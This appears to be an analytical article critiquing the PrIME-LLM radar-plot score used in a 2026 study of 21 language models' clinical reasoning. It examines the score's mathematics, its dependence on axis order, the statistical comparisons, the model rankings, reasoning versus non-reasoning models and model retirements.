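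| Diagnostic testing, final diagnosis | 0.83 × 0.95 | 0.7885 |
| Final diagnosis, management | 0.95 × 0.88 | 0.8360 |
| Management, miscellaneous | 0.88 × 0.90 | 0.7920 |
| Miscellaneous, differential diagnosis | 0.90 × 0.75 | 0.6750 |

The products add up to 3.714, and a fifth of that is 0.743. The model's average accuracy over the five domains is much higher, at 0.862.

A model with 88% accuracy in every domain would score only 0.77, so the score is not the percentage of answers a model got right. Mass General Brigham's press release gives the lowest and highest scores as 64% and 78%, which could mislead readers into thinking that the best models got 22% of the test wrong.

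### Whether the score separates the models more widely

The 21 models' overall accuracies ranged from 0.81 to 0.90, a spread of 0.09, while their PrIME-LLM scores ranged from 0.64 to 0.78, a spread of 0.14. Rao and colleagues present the wider spread as a strength of the score and conclude that it revealed "critical reasoning gaps" that traditional benchmarks obscure.

The score spreads the models more widely than accuracy does, mostly because it is close to the square of a model's average accuracy. If a model has the same accuracy in every domain, all five products equal the square of that accuracy, and so does the score. If accuracy varies between domains, the score is still very close to the square of the average. In the worked example, the average accuracy is 0.862 and its square is 0.743, which matches the score to three decimal places. Squaring the overall accuracies of 0.81 and 0.90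 gives 0.66 and 0.81, a gap of 0.15, so squaring alone would have spread the models at least as widely as the score did.

Squaring the accuracies spreads them out but adds no information about how the models reason. Cubing them would spread them further, over a range of 0.53 to 0.73, and would add no information either. Near 0.85, squaring enlarges any small difference about 1.7 times, including differences due to random error. Two models with accuracies of 0.85 and 0.87 end up 0.034 apart instead of 0.020, but chance variation of 0.01 between runs also becomes 0.017, so it is no easier to tell the models apart.

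The same factor of 1.7 appears in the study's regressions. Models optimised to work through intermediate steps had question-level accuracy 0.04 higher and PrIME-LLM scores 0.07 higher, which is close to 0.04 times 1.7 (0.068).

A fairer test of separation would count how many pairs of models differ significantly on each measure. Rao and colleagues report that PrIME-LLM scores differed significantly between models (F = 50.96), but the main text has no equivalent statistic for accuracy. They also planned different statistical tests for the two measures, which would make a direct comparison difficult.

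### How little the ranking changes

Rao and colleagues report a Spearman correlation of 0.98 between accuracy and PrIME-LLM score. This statistic measures how closely two rankings agree, and a value of 1 means they are identical. With 21 models, 0.98 means that a typical model's rank differs by about one place between the two rankings.

The paper cites the correlation in the same sentence as its claim that raw accuracy obscures important differences, but the correlation is better evidence against that claim. If accuracy had hidden serious weaknesses that the score exposed, some models should have ranked much lower by score than by accuracy.

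Squaring cannot change the order of the models, so the few changes in rank must have another cause. One likely cause is that PrIME-LLM weights every domain equally, while overall accuracy presumably weights every question equally. If most of the 29 cases have one differential diagnosis question, that domain makes up about 12% of the 258 questions but a fifth of the PrIME-LLM score.

This would also explain why the scores are slightly lower than the squares of the overall accuracies. The square roots of the scores, 0.64 and 0.78, are 0.80 and 0.88, one or two points below the overall accuracies of 0.81 and 0.90. In the worked example, cutting the weight of differential diagnosis from 20% to 12% would raise the average by a similar amount, from 0.862 to about 0.873.

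Giving more weight to the weakest stage, differential diagnosis, is sensible because a doctor has to get through it before anything else. But this doesn't require a radar plot, since a plain average of the five domain accuracies gives differential diagnosis exactly the same weight as the plot does.

Rao and colleagues write that they used accuracies "per vignette" to calculate the scores, but it is not clear whether they averaged the accuracies over the cases first or calculated an area for each case and then averaged the areas. If a model got 100% in every domain of one case and 60% in every domain of another, its score would be 0.64 by the first method and 0.68 by the second. The reported scores fit the first method slightly better, because the second would tend to push them above the squares of the average accuracies rather than below.

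### What an uneven profile costs

To check whether the score penalises uneven performance as intended, call the model's average accuracy m, and let d₁ to d₅ be the distances of the five domains from it, with a minus sign for domains below the average. The first product is then:

r₁r₂ = (m + d₁)(m + d₂) = m² + m(d₁ + d₂) + d₁d₂

When all five products are added together, each distance appears twice in the middle terms. The distances sum to zero, because they are measured from the average, so the middle terms disappear:

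S = m² + (d₁d₂ + d₂d₃ + d₃d₄ + d₄d₅ + d₅d₁) / 5

The score is the square of the average plus a correction, and only the correction depends on how much the model's scores vary between domains. The product of two neighbouring domains' distances from the average is negative when one is strong and the other weak, which lowers the score, and positive when both are strong or both are weak, which raises it. In the worked example, these effects almost cancel, leaving a correction of −0.0002.

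Peter Attia MD illustrates the penalty with a model that gets 50% in one domain but averages 85%, and whose score is "dragged down more by the gap". If that model got 93.75% in each of the other four domains, it would score 0.715, only 0.008 less than the 0.723 for a model with 85% in every domain. A model with about 84.5% in every domain would also score 0.715, so the gap of nearly 44 points lowers the score about as much as losing half a point of accuracy in every domain.

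When four domains have equal scores and the fifth is lower, the penalty is the square of one fifth of the gap. A gap of 10 points (0.10) lowers the score by 0.0004, and a gap of 45 points lowers it by 0.0081. The two models that illustrated the case for the new measure both average 88%, but one has a 45-point gap because it gets only 52% in differential diagnosis. That model would score 0.766, and the other 0.774. The three runs of Grok 4, one of the top models, differed by more than that, with scores from 0.77 to 0.79.

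Rao and colleagues also write that a model must perform well in all domains to achieve a high score, which is true of a score near 1 but not of the scores in the study. A model with perfect accuracy in four domains and 45% in differential diagnosis would score 0.78, the same as the best of the 21 models.

A weak domain does lower the score. If the model in the worked example raised its differential diagnosis accuracy from 0.75 to 0.89, the average of its other four domains, its score would rise from 0.743 to 0.791. In that sense, Peter Attia MD is right to say that differential diagnosis pulled the scores down. But the plain average would also rise, from 0.862 to 0.890, and the square of 0.890 is 0.792, almost the same as the new score. Losing the same number of points evenly across all five domains would have lowered the model's score by almost exactly as much.

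### The order of the domains

The correction depends on which domains are next to each other on the plot, so the same five accuracies can produce different scores. Suppose one model gets 100% in the first two domains and 50% in the other three. Its average is 0.70 and its score is 0.50. A second model with 70% in every domain has the same average but scores 0.49. If the order of the domains changes so that the first model's accuracies are 100%, 50%, 100%, 50% and 50%, its score falls to 0.45, while the second model's stays at 0.49.

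Five domains allow 12 distinct orders, because fixing one domain at the top leaves 24 ways to arrange the other four, and these form 12 mirror-image pairs with equal areas. Averaged over the 12 orders, the correction is minus a quarter of the variance of the five accuracies, so unevenness lowers the score on average. In a particular order, though, unevenness may raise the score.

The effect is small for a realistic model. The worked example's score ranges from 0.740 to 0.744 across the 12 orders. A different order could swap two nearly tied models but couldn't move the lowest-scoring model to the top.

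The first four domains are consecutive stages of a workup, so Rao and colleagues had a natural order to follow and are unlikely to have chosen it to suit a particular model. However, this order puts differential diagnosis next to diagnostic testing, the two domains in which the models had the most consistent deficits. Two adjacent weak domains give a positive product, so the order slightly softens the penalty.

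### Criticism of radar-plot areas

Researchers in other fields had pointed out the problem with axis order long before PrIME-LLM. Feldman, in *Filled Radar Charts Should not be Used to Compare Social Indicators*, objected to ranking places by the area of their charts because reordering the measures can reverse the ranking. Reordering can also reverse the trend for one place, so that an improvement over time looks like a decline. This second problem would matter to a hospital that used PrIME-LLM to track a model across versions.

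*The Shape of Relations to Come*, an article that favours using radar charts to analyse behaviour, concedes that the area depends on the order of the axes when there are more than three. In one chart, it places two measures on opposite sides to make the figure more symmetrical.

Daly and colleagues demonstrated the effect on published data. They compared the radar plot areas of 13 dietary oils and fats that earlier researchers had ranked by their effects on total cholesterol, LDL cholesterol, HDL cholesterol and triglycerides. Four axes can be arranged in three distinct orders, two of which gave the same areas. Switching to the third order moved safflower oil from fourth place to sixth and beef fat from 11th to ninth, while the top three stayed the same.

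Several groups have suggested repairs, but these do not give Rao and colleagues the penalty they wanted:

- Daly and colleagues recommend the spie chart, a pie chart in which each slice extends as far from the centre as its measurement. Its area doesn't depend on the order.
- Lu, Tong and colleagues (2024), in *OrigamiPlot*, call filled radar charts "fundamentally misleading" for comparing overall results. Their software adds an extra spoke between each pair of neighbours, with a fixed point on it.
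- *Multidimensional mechanics*, a study of biological materials, keeps the radar chart and picks the order of axes that gives the largest total area.

With equal slices, the area of a spie chart is the average of the squared measurements, which rewards unevenness. The model with four domains at 93.75% and one at 50% would get 0.753, well ahead of the 0.723 for a model with 85% in every domain. Similarly, among the 13 oils, safflower oil ranked first by spie chart even though it was the worst for HDL cholesterol.

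In an origami plot, each measurement forms triangles only with fixed points, so the area rises in direct proportion to each measurement. If the fixed points are the same for every model, the models rank as they would by a plain average, with no penalty. Choosing the order of measurements that produces the largest area would give the worked example 0.744. This is slightly more than the square of its average, so it would get a small bonus instead of a small penalty.

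At least one other medical comparison of language models in 2026 used polygon areas. In *Evaluating the Performance of Five Leading Large Language Models*, Lu, Wei and colleagues (2026) asked five models 93 questions about infertility and measured the answers in six ways. Specialists rated accuracy, comprehensiveness and humanistic care (respect and emotional support for the patient), and three formulas estimated how hard the text was to read. The researchers put all six results on a scale from 0 to 100 and ranked the models by the area of the polygon each formed on a radar chart. Kimi 2.5 came first with 11,594.33, and GPT-5.2 Plus came last with 5,555.83.

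These areas are hard to interpret because the researchers did not divide them by the maximum possible area. A perfect score on six axes would be about 25,981, so Kimi 2.5 covered 45% of the chart and GPT-5.2 Plus covered 21%. Kimi 2.5 ranked first even though its answers were at about a ninth-grade reading level and the prompt had asked for a sixth-grade level.

The order of the axes may have helped it. The caption lists the three quality ratings and then the three readability formulas. If the chart uses that order, a model that is strong in one group and weak in the other has similar scores on most neighbouring axes. At the extreme, a model with full marks for quality and zero for readability would cover a third of the chart, but its area would be zero if the two groups alternated.

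### Equal weights and a single number

Rao and colleagues weight the domains equally because they think sound clinical reasoning requires competence at every stage, and because the *MSD Manual* treats each stage as a necessary part of one workup. Equal weighting is a reasonable starting point when there is no agreed way to say how much worse a missed diagnosis is than a wrong treatment. It is harder to defend for the miscellaneous questions, which count as much as differential diagnosis even though they may not concern the patient in the case.

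The weights are also not exactly equal in practice. *Beyond the Trade-off Curve* (2025), a paper on comparing anonymised datasets, points out that a measure's contribution to the area of a radar chart depends on its neighbours as well as on its own value. In the worked example, one more percentage point in management would add 0.0037 to the score, because management lies between two strong domains, while one more point in differential diagnosis would add 0.0035. The score therefore rewards improving management, which is already good, slightly more than improving the weakest stage, whereas a measure that penalised imbalance should do the reverse.

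The single number the group wanted, the PrIME-LLM score, is harder to interpret than an average. A hospital manager knows roughly what 86% accuracy means, but has to take the square root of a score of 0.74 to get close to that figure.

The last reason is flexibility. The calculation does extend to benchmarks with more tasks, but the problem with the order grows quickly. *A theory of best choice selection through objective arguments* (2024) shows that three criteria give the same area in any order, while four can give three different areas. Six tasks allow 60 orders, and ten allow 181,440. Many benchmarks also lack a natural sequence like that of a workup, so whoever calculates the score would have to pick an order more or less arbitrarily.

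The penalty also shrinks as the number of tasks grows. With ten tasks, one weak result lowers the score by the square of a tenth of the gap, so a gap of 45 points would lower it by only 0.002. The same score could therefore reflect quite different levels of balance on two benchmarks with different numbers of tasks.

### Other ways to combine the domains

There are simpler ways to penalise a weak result, and they don't depend on the order of the domains. The geometric mean of five accuracies is the fifth root of their product, the harmonic mean is five divided by the sum of their reciprocals, and the minimum is the lowest of the five. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025), which proposes a measure of progress towards artificial general intelligence, places these on one scale. The scale runs from the ordinary average, where strengths can fully make up for weaknesses, to the minimum, where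 they can't make up for them at all.

The table compares these measures on three sets of accuracies mentioned earlier. It uses the square root of the PrIME-LLM score so that all the measures are on the same scale.

| Measure | 85% in every domain | Four at 93.75%, one at 50% | Worked example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 0.850 | 0.850 | 0.862 |
| Square root of PrIME-LLM score | 0.850 | 0.845 | 0.862 |
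| Geometric mean | 0.850 | 0.827 | 0.859 |
| Harmonic mean | 0.850 | 0.798 | 0.856 |
| Minimum | 0.850 | 0.500 | 0.750 |

PrIME-LLM is very close to the ordinary average. The geometric mean penalises the lopsided model about five times as heavily and gives the largest reward for improving the weakest domain. Its main drawback is that a single zero makes the whole result zero. *The Token Efficiency Index* (2026), which ranks organisations by how efficiently they use AI, avoids this by replacing zeros with a tiny positive number. Zeros would hardly ever be a problem for these models, whose accuracies are far above zero.

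Switching to the geometric mean probably wouldn't reorder the 21 models much either. *ATLAS* (2026), a test of how models handle long texts, ranked 26 models by the harmonic mean of three category scores, then re-ranked them by the ordinary average and the geometric mean. Both new rankings had a correlation of at least 0.995 with the original, and no model moved more than three places. When models have broadly similar strengths and weaknesses, most averages rank them similarly. The last column of the table suggests the same for clinical reasoning, since only the minimum is far from the rest.

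Ranking models by their weakest result instead of their average can change the order considerably. *Position* (2026), a paper on the limits of evaluation scores, compared the two methods on HELM, a set of public leaderboards from Stanford University. On a leaderboard of 22 models, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.87. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from fifth place by average to 12th by weakest result because it scored only 0.28 on a set of advanced mathematics problems. On another leaderboard, with 54 models, the two rankings had no model in common in their top five.

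The minimum is closer to what Succi describes, a measure that exposes a weakness an average would hide. But it ignores everything except the weakest domain, which for nearly all of these models is differential diagnosis, so ranking them by minimum would amount to ranking them by differential diagnosis, perhaps based on about 30 questions. The minimum also doesn't adjust for how hard each domain is. In the larger HELM leaderboard, for example, the weakest result was consistently a translation test, whose scoring method gives low marks even to good translations.

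If differential diagnosis is what matters, reporting it separately is simpler. Daly and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about psoriasis drugs. Of eight treatments, ixekizumab was the best at clearing the skin but the second worst for patients stopping treatment because of side effects. When the researchers combined benefits and harms into one area, it ranked second overall, and the combined result no longer showed the problem with side effects. They recommend plotting benefits against harms instead.

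A table of five accuracies for each of the 21 models would fit on one page. A hospital that wanted a model to suggest possible diagnoses could sort the table by differential diagnosis, and one that wanted help with treatment plans could sort it by management.

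## How the 21 models ranked

Grok 4 and GPT-5 shared the highest PrIME-LLM score, 0.78, and Gemini 1.5 Flash had the lowest published score, 0.64. No other model's score appears in the article's main text or the Mass General Brigham press release, but a supplementary table gives the full list. In the main text, Rao and colleagues describe a leading group and a bottom group. The table below uses "middle" for the ten models they place in neither.

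| Developer | Model | Date | Reasoning model | Score or group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | May to November 2024 | No | Bottom |
| OpenAI | GPT-o1 | December 2024 | Yes | Middle, above GPT-4o |
| OpenAI | GPT-o3-Mini | January 2025 | Yes | Middle |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | No | Leading |
| OpenAI | GPT-o1-Pro | March 2025 | Yes | Middle, above GPT-4o |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 | August 2025 | Yes | 0.78, leading |
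| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | No | Middle |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June or October 2024 | No | Middle |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Haiku | October 2024 | No | Bottom |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | Yes | Middle |
| Anthropic | Claude 4.5 Opus | November 2025 | Yes | Leading |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 1.5 Flash | September 2024 | No | 0.64, bottom |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 1.5 Pro | September 2024 | No | Bottom |
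| Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.0 Flash | February 2025 | No | Bottom |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 2025 | Yes | Middle |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.0 Pro | November 2025 | Yes | Leading |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.0 Flash | December 2025 | Yes | Leading |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V3 | December 2024 | No | Middle |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | Yes | Middle |
| xAI | Grok 3 | February 2025 | No | Middle, below Grok 4 |
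| xAI | Grok 4 | July 2025 | Yes | 0.78, leading |

The dates for Claude and most of the GPT models come from the version names in Anthropic's *Model deprecations* and OpenAI's *Deprecations*, and can differ from the public launch dates by a few weeks or months. The Gemini 1.5 dates are for version 002, as listed by Google Cloud. The other dates are launch dates. GPT-4o had three dated versions and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had two, and the researchers do not specify in the main text which ones they tested.

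### A tie at the top

Rao and colleagues compared the models' three-run averages using Tukey's honestly significant difference test, which checks whether the gap between two averages is larger than the variation between runs could easily produce. With 21 models there are 210 pairs, so an ordinary 5% threshold would flag about ten pairs as different even if all the models were equally good. The Tukey test therefore requires a larger gap before it counts two models as different.

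Six models made up the leading group: both Gemini 3.0 models, GPT-4.5, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus and Grok 4. Many of the differences between them were not significant.

The main text does not give the smallest gap between two models' averages that counted as significant, but the other statistics allow a rough estimate. The reported F value of 50.96 compares the variation between models with the variation between runs of the same model. That value and the overall spread of the scores imply that a single run was typically about 0.01 from its model's average, and that two averages had to be 0.03 to 0.04 apart to differ significantly. By that estimate, a model that averaged 0.75 would be statistically tied with Grok 4.

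Grok 4 is therefore not a clear winner, even though Rao and colleagues single it out in their summary of the findings. When Medical Economics asked Succi whether the models differed meaningfully, he answered, "They were similar, to be honest," referring mainly to the latest models. Across all 21, the difference seems meaningful, because the least accurate model lost 19% of the available credit and the most accurate lost 10%.

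### Two models described as the lowest

Rao and colleagues are inconsistent about which model came last. In the article's opening summary, Gemini 1.5 Flash "performed lowest", and it is also last in the press release. But in the results section, Claude 3.5 Haiku has the lowest PrIME-LLM scores.

The most likely explanation is a near tie. Rao and colleagues describe Claude 3.5 Haiku as comparable to Gemini 1.5 Flash, so both averages may round to 0.64. One of the two statements may also be left over from an earlier draft. The discrepancy matters little in practice because the test could not distinguish the two models.

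Claude 3.5 Haiku was also comparable to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and scored below all the other models. If a gap of 0.03 to 0.04 was significant, all five models in the bottom group scored between 0.64 and 0.68.

### From one version to the next

Newer versions generally did better than older ones from the same developer, most clearly at Google DeepMind. Rao and colleagues placed Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 2.0 Flash in the bottom group. Less than a year after Gemini 2.0 Flash came out, Gemini 3.0 Pro and the smaller, cheaper Gemini 3.0 Flash were both in the leading group.

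Gemini 2.5 Pro came out between those generations. The main text does not give its score, but it and the other 10 reasoning models averaged 0.76, with a standard error of only 0.003. The standard error would have been larger if any of them had averaged below about 0.69, which puts Gemini 2.5 Pro's score between about 0.69 and the maximum of 0.78.

OpenAI's models also improved, though unevenly. GPT-4o was in the bottom group, and GPT-o1, GPT-o1-Pro, GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 all scored higher. GPT-4.5 was in the leading group, although it isn't a reasoning model and came out in February 2025, six months before GPT-5. GPT-o3-Mini, a small reasoning model, scored at least 0.69, based on the same calculation used for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

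Newer Anthropic models did not always score higher. Claude 3 Opus outscored Claude 3.5 Haiku, which is about eight months newer. Opus was Anthropic's largest model at the time and Haiku is its small, inexpensive line, so the two differ in size as well as age. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also outscored Claude 3.5 Haiku. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is a reasoning model and must have scored at least 0.69, and Claude 4.5 Opus was in the leading group.

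xAI and DeepSeek had only two models each. Grok 4 outperformed Grok 3, which had come out five months earlier. Rao and colleagues do not describe a trend for DeepSeek in the text. This is a pity, because DeepSeek built R1 by training the base model behind V3 to reason, and released it only a month later. The two models are therefore about as close as the study gets to a comparison in which only the reasoning differs. R1 scored at least 0.69, but V3's score is needed to say whether the extra training helped.

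The timing of the tests may have slightly affected these trends. The researchers used GPT-4.5 through OpenAI's API, where it was shut down on 14 July 2025. GPT-5 came out in August and Gemini 3.0 Flash in December, so the medical students may have marked older and newer models months apart. If they became more lenient over the year, newer models would have scored slightly higher as a result. The main text does not mention a check for this.

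### Why developer averages mislead

Rao and colleagues also averaged the scores by developer. According to HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026), the GPT models scored highest overall. Succi told Medical Economics that Grok and ChatGPT tended to be at the top. But the differences between developers were not statistically significant, and Rao and colleagues warn against using them to choose a model.

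One reason for the warning is that the averages hide large differences between models in the same family. Gemini's average combines the model with the lowest published score and two of the six leaders. A hospital that avoided Gemini for its average would rule out Gemini 3.0 Pro because of models that Google had already replaced.

The averages also depend on which versions the researchers included. Four of OpenAI's six models were reasoning models, compared with two of Anthropic's five and half of those from the other three developers. If every reasoning model scored 0.76 and every other model 0.68, regardless of developer, OpenAI would average 0.73, Anthropic 0.71 and the other three developers 0.72. OpenAI would come first only because a larger share of its models were reasoning models.

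Model age has a similar effect. Both Grok models date from 2025, while three of the five Claude models date from 2024. Adding one more old Claude model would lower Anthropic's average without making Claude 4.5 Opus any worse.

### Reasoning models against the rest

The 11 reasoning models averaged 0.76 and the other ten averaged 0.67. Cohen's d for the difference was 2.60, meaning the gap between the averages was 2.60 times the typical spread of scores within the groups. Researchers conventionally call anything above 0.8 large.

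The averages do not quite fit the other statistics. The 95% confidence interval for the non-reasoning group is 0.67 to 0.70, and an average is normally in the middle of its interval, about 0.685 here. In the study's regression, the advantage of reasoning models is also 0.07, not 0.09. The non-reasoning average was therefore probably 0.68 or 0.69, and the gap about 0.07.

The corrected average also gives a rough idea of four scores missing from the main text. If the bottom five models averaged 0.66 and GPT-4.5 scored about 0.76, the other four non-reasoning models (Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Grok 3) would have averaged about 0.70.

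Rao and colleagues reasonably call the gains from reasoning "modest", since reasoning models were about 4 points more accurate per question. Cohen's d was still large, at 2.60, because it divides the difference between the groups' average scores by the typical spread within each group, which was only about 0.03.

The researchers also calculated a 99% chance that a randomly chosen score from a reasoning model would be higher than one from a non-reasoning model. The usual formula gives 97% for a Cohen's d of 2.60. Even 97% is hard to reconcile with GPT-4.5's place in the leading group, since it supplied three of the 30 non-reasoning scores.

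#### Runs are not extra models

The comparison is between 33 scores and 30 scores, which come from 11 and ten models respectively, each run three times. Running Grok 4 again shows how consistent it is, but adds very little information about whether reasoning models in general do better.

Treating every run as a separate data point therefore makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The reported t statistic is 9.98 and the P value is about two in a trillion. If each model counted once, t would be about 6 and the P value about one in 100,000. The difference would still be far too large to explain by chance, so the more important question is what caused it.

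#### Newer models and reasoning models are largely the same

Every model in the table from before December 2024 is a non-reasoning model, and every model from after February 2025 is a reasoning model. Developers also improved their training data and methods over that period, so the reasoning models' 0.07 advantage includes whatever those improvements contributed.

A fairer comparison would use only the eight models from the three months in between. Four are reasoning models (GPT-o1, GPT-o3-Mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1) and four are non-reasoning models (GPT-4.5, Grok 3, DeepSeek V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash). The non-reasoning models had mixed results in the published groups, with GPT-4.5 among the leaders and Gemini 2.0 Flash near the bottom. Anyone with the supplementary table could make this comparison, but eight models are too few for a firm answer.

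#### Some reasoning models ran without their reasoning mode

The researchers left optional reasoning off, but the 11 reasoning models differed in how much of their reasoning was optional.

| How reasoning worked | Models |
|---|---|
| Always on | GPT-o1, GPT-o1-Pro, GPT-o3-Mini, DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 |
| On by default, but adjustable | GPT-5, Gemini 3.0 Pro, Gemini 3.0 Flash |
| Off unless the user turned it on | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 4.5 Opus |

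The analysis counts the two Claude models as reasoning models, but they presumably answered without their extended reasoning mode. GPT-5 and the Gemini 3.0 models are less clear cases. With default settings they would have reasoned before answering, but "not enabled" could also mean that the researchers used the lowest reasoning setting available.

The labels are not entirely consistent either. Rao and colleagues put Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the reasoning group and Grok 3 in the non-reasoning group, although Grok 3 also launched with an optional reasoning mode and the xAI announcement they cite is titled *Grok 3 Beta: the age of reasoning agents*. Their definition leaves room for judgement, since it covers models that a developer optimised for reasoning through design, training or the way the model produces answers.

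At least two of the top six models, GPT-4.5 and Claude 4.5 Opus, therefore probably earned their scores without a long reasoning phase. This is evidence against the simple explanation that models score well because they reason before answering. Claude 4.5 Opus may have benefited from reasoning training even with its reasoning mode off, and it might have scored higher with the mode on.

Testing the same model with reasoning on and off would separate the effect of reasoning from the effect of the model's age. *Process-Oriented, Behaviorally Anchored Assessment of Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* is a September 2026 protocol for a study that would measure how extended thinking affects clinical reasoning.

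### What the error bars leave out

The error bars on the PrIME-LLM scores are standard errors from the three runs. They reflect the randomness in a model's answers and some of the differences between markers. They are small, with Grok 4 scoring between 0.77 and 0.79 across its runs and Gemini 1.5 Flash between 0.63 and 0.65.

All three runs used the same 29 cases, so the error bars do not show how the scores would change with other cases. A model might do well partly because the set includes several heart problems and few skin diseases. It would then do well in every run, and its error bar would stay small.

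The group's 2023 study gives a rough idea of how much the choice of cases matters. ChatGPT's accuracy on individual cases ranged from 55.9% to 83.8%, which suggests a standard deviation of about 7 points. If the newer models varied as much, the choice of 29 cases would add a standard error of about 1.2 points to a model's accuracy and 0.02 to its PrIME-LLM score. This is about three times the standard error from repeating the runs.

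The choice of cases affects the ranking less than the scores. Rao and colleagues found that some vignettes were difficult for models from every developer, and replacing one of these with an easier case would raise all the scores without changing the order much. The order changes only when a case suits one model better than another. The gap of 0.14 between Grok 4 and Gemini 1.5 Flash is too large for a different set of cases to reverse, but the six leaders may be only 0.01 or 0.02 apart, so a different set could easily put another model first.

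For overall accuracy, the researchers compared the models question by question, which takes some of this variation into account. They could not do the same for PrIME-LLM because they calculated only one score per run.

Bootstrapping would give a better estimate without new testing. The researchers would draw 29 cases at random from the existing 29, allowing repeats, and recalculate all 21 scores. After doing this several thousand times, they could report how often each model came first. A hospital would learn more from a hypothetical result like "Grok 4 led in 40% of the draws" than from a score of 0.78 with a narrow error bar.

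### Which models were still available in December 2026

Mass General Brigham said the study included the latest models "at the time of submission", but some were no longer available in ChatGPT when the article appeared on 13 April 2026. OpenAI (2026) had announced in January that it would remove GPT-4o and GPT-5 from ChatGPT on 13 February, so one of the two top-scoring models was removed two months before its score was published.

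Developers often keep a model available to software companies after they stop offering it to the public. The next table shows when OpenAI and Anthropic withdrew, or planned to withdraw, the tested models from their APIs.

| Model | Leaves the developer's API | Suggested replacement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 14 July 2025 | GPT-4.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28 October 2025 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 5 January 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
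| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 19 February 2026 | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19 February 2026 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
| GPT-o1, GPT-o1-Pro, GPT-o3-Mini | 23 October 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| GPT-5 | 11 December 2026 | GPT-6.1 Sol |
| GPT-4o (last versions) | 14 January 2027 | GPT-6 Luna |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 22 January 2027 | Claude Opus 5.5 |

The dates for GPT-5 and GPT-4o come from OpenAI's November 2026 list. Paying users could still use GPT-4.5 on the ChatGPT website for almost a year after it left the API, until 27 June 2026 according to OpenAI's *Model release notes*. Other companies that host Claude models set their own schedules, so some Claude models may stay available there for longer. On the developers' own APIs, only three of the 11 OpenAI and Anthropic models remained in early December 2026, and all three were due to be removed within seven weeks.

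Google Cloud also scheduled both Gemini 1.5 models for retirement on 24 September 2025, and by late 2026 Google was offering Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Neon. According to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, Google has sent requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.8 Flash since 1 December 2026. A hospital that chose Gemini 2.5 Pro for its score and left its software unchanged would now get answers from a model that was not in the study.

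Withdrawing a model also makes its results harder to check, because other researchers can no longer rerun the 29 cases on it. Anthropic lists the loss of access for "ongoing and comparative studies" among the drawbacks of retiring models.

Newer models would probably score higher, given the trend from 2024 to 2025, but nobody appears to have published PrIME-LLM scores for them. In April 2026, Manso García told Science Media Centre Spain that the measure was promising but not yet widely validated, and there is little sign that this has changed. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) cites the study's finding on differential diagnosis but recommends judging models on several dimensions separately, because a single overall score oversimplifies complex reasoning.

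The work involved may also put people off. Calculating the area takes seconds, but to add one new model in the same way, a team would first have to mark 774 free-text answers by hand, 258 for each of the three runs.

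## Which stages of the workup the models got wrong

The models were least accurate in differential diagnosis and second least accurate in diagnostic testing. Rao and colleagues estimated the gaps between domains with a regression on accuracy on individual questions. Diagnostic testing appears to be the baseline, since it is the only domain without its own figure. The last column of the table is an estimate made by adding the regression gaps to the 75% that Peter Attia MD gives for differential diagnosis.

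| Domain | Difference from diagnostic testing | 95% confidence interval | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differential diagnosis | −0.08 | −0.09 to −0.06 | 75% |
| Diagnostic testing | Baseline | | 83% |
| Management | +0.05 | 0.04 to 0.07 | 88% |
| Miscellaneous | +0.08 | 0.07 to 0.09 | 91% |
| Final diagnosis | +0.13 | 0.12 to 0.15 | 96% |

The confidence intervals probably understate how much the gaps would change with other cases. The interval for differential diagnosis is 3 points wide here, compared with 14 points in the group's 2023 study of ChatGPT. It is narrower because the new study tested more models, without adding any cases.

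### The five domains

Every model failed more than 80% of the differential diagnosis questions on the strict measure, which requires a perfect list. Claude 4.5 Opus, one of the six leading models, was 5 points less accurate on differential diagnosis than on diagnostic testing (95% confidence interval 3 to 7 points). The average gap was 8 points, so the newest models may perform slightly more evenly across the two stages, but one model is not enough to tell.

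Some cases were hard for models from every developer. Rao and colleagues take this as a sign of broad limits in reasoning, but a debatable answer key could also make every model fail the same question. Asking several doctors to answer the hardest cases would help distinguish between the two explanations.

Nearly every model was significantly less accurate in diagnostic testing than in final diagnosis. The gap was 12 points for GPT-4o, 15 for DeepSeek V3 and 16 for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The interval for GPT-4o's gap runs from 4 to 19 points, so its true gap may be no smaller than the other two. Rao and colleagues name 17 models with a significant gap, and the four they don't name include Grok 4 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. Those two models' leading scores may come partly from choosing tests well.

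Final diagnosis had the lowest failure rates, below 40% for all models. Iraola Iribarren reports that success ranged from around 60% to over 90% depending on the model, which is consistent with the strict measure. That is a spread of at least 30 points, while failure rates in differential diagnosis, which lay between 80% and 100%, can have varied by at most 20. So on this measure, the choice of model matters more for final diagnosis than for differential diagnosis.

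The models scored 13 points higher on management than on differential diagnosis, even though management questions can also have several right answers, as the treatment question in the chest pain case does. Having to select several options therefore does not by itself explain why differential diagnosis was the weakest stage.

The miscellaneous questions, which test general knowledge related to the case, came second. The models scored about 16 points higher on these than on deciding which conditions a patient might have, which supports Rao and colleagues' complaint that tests of medical knowledge overstate how well a model can work through a case.

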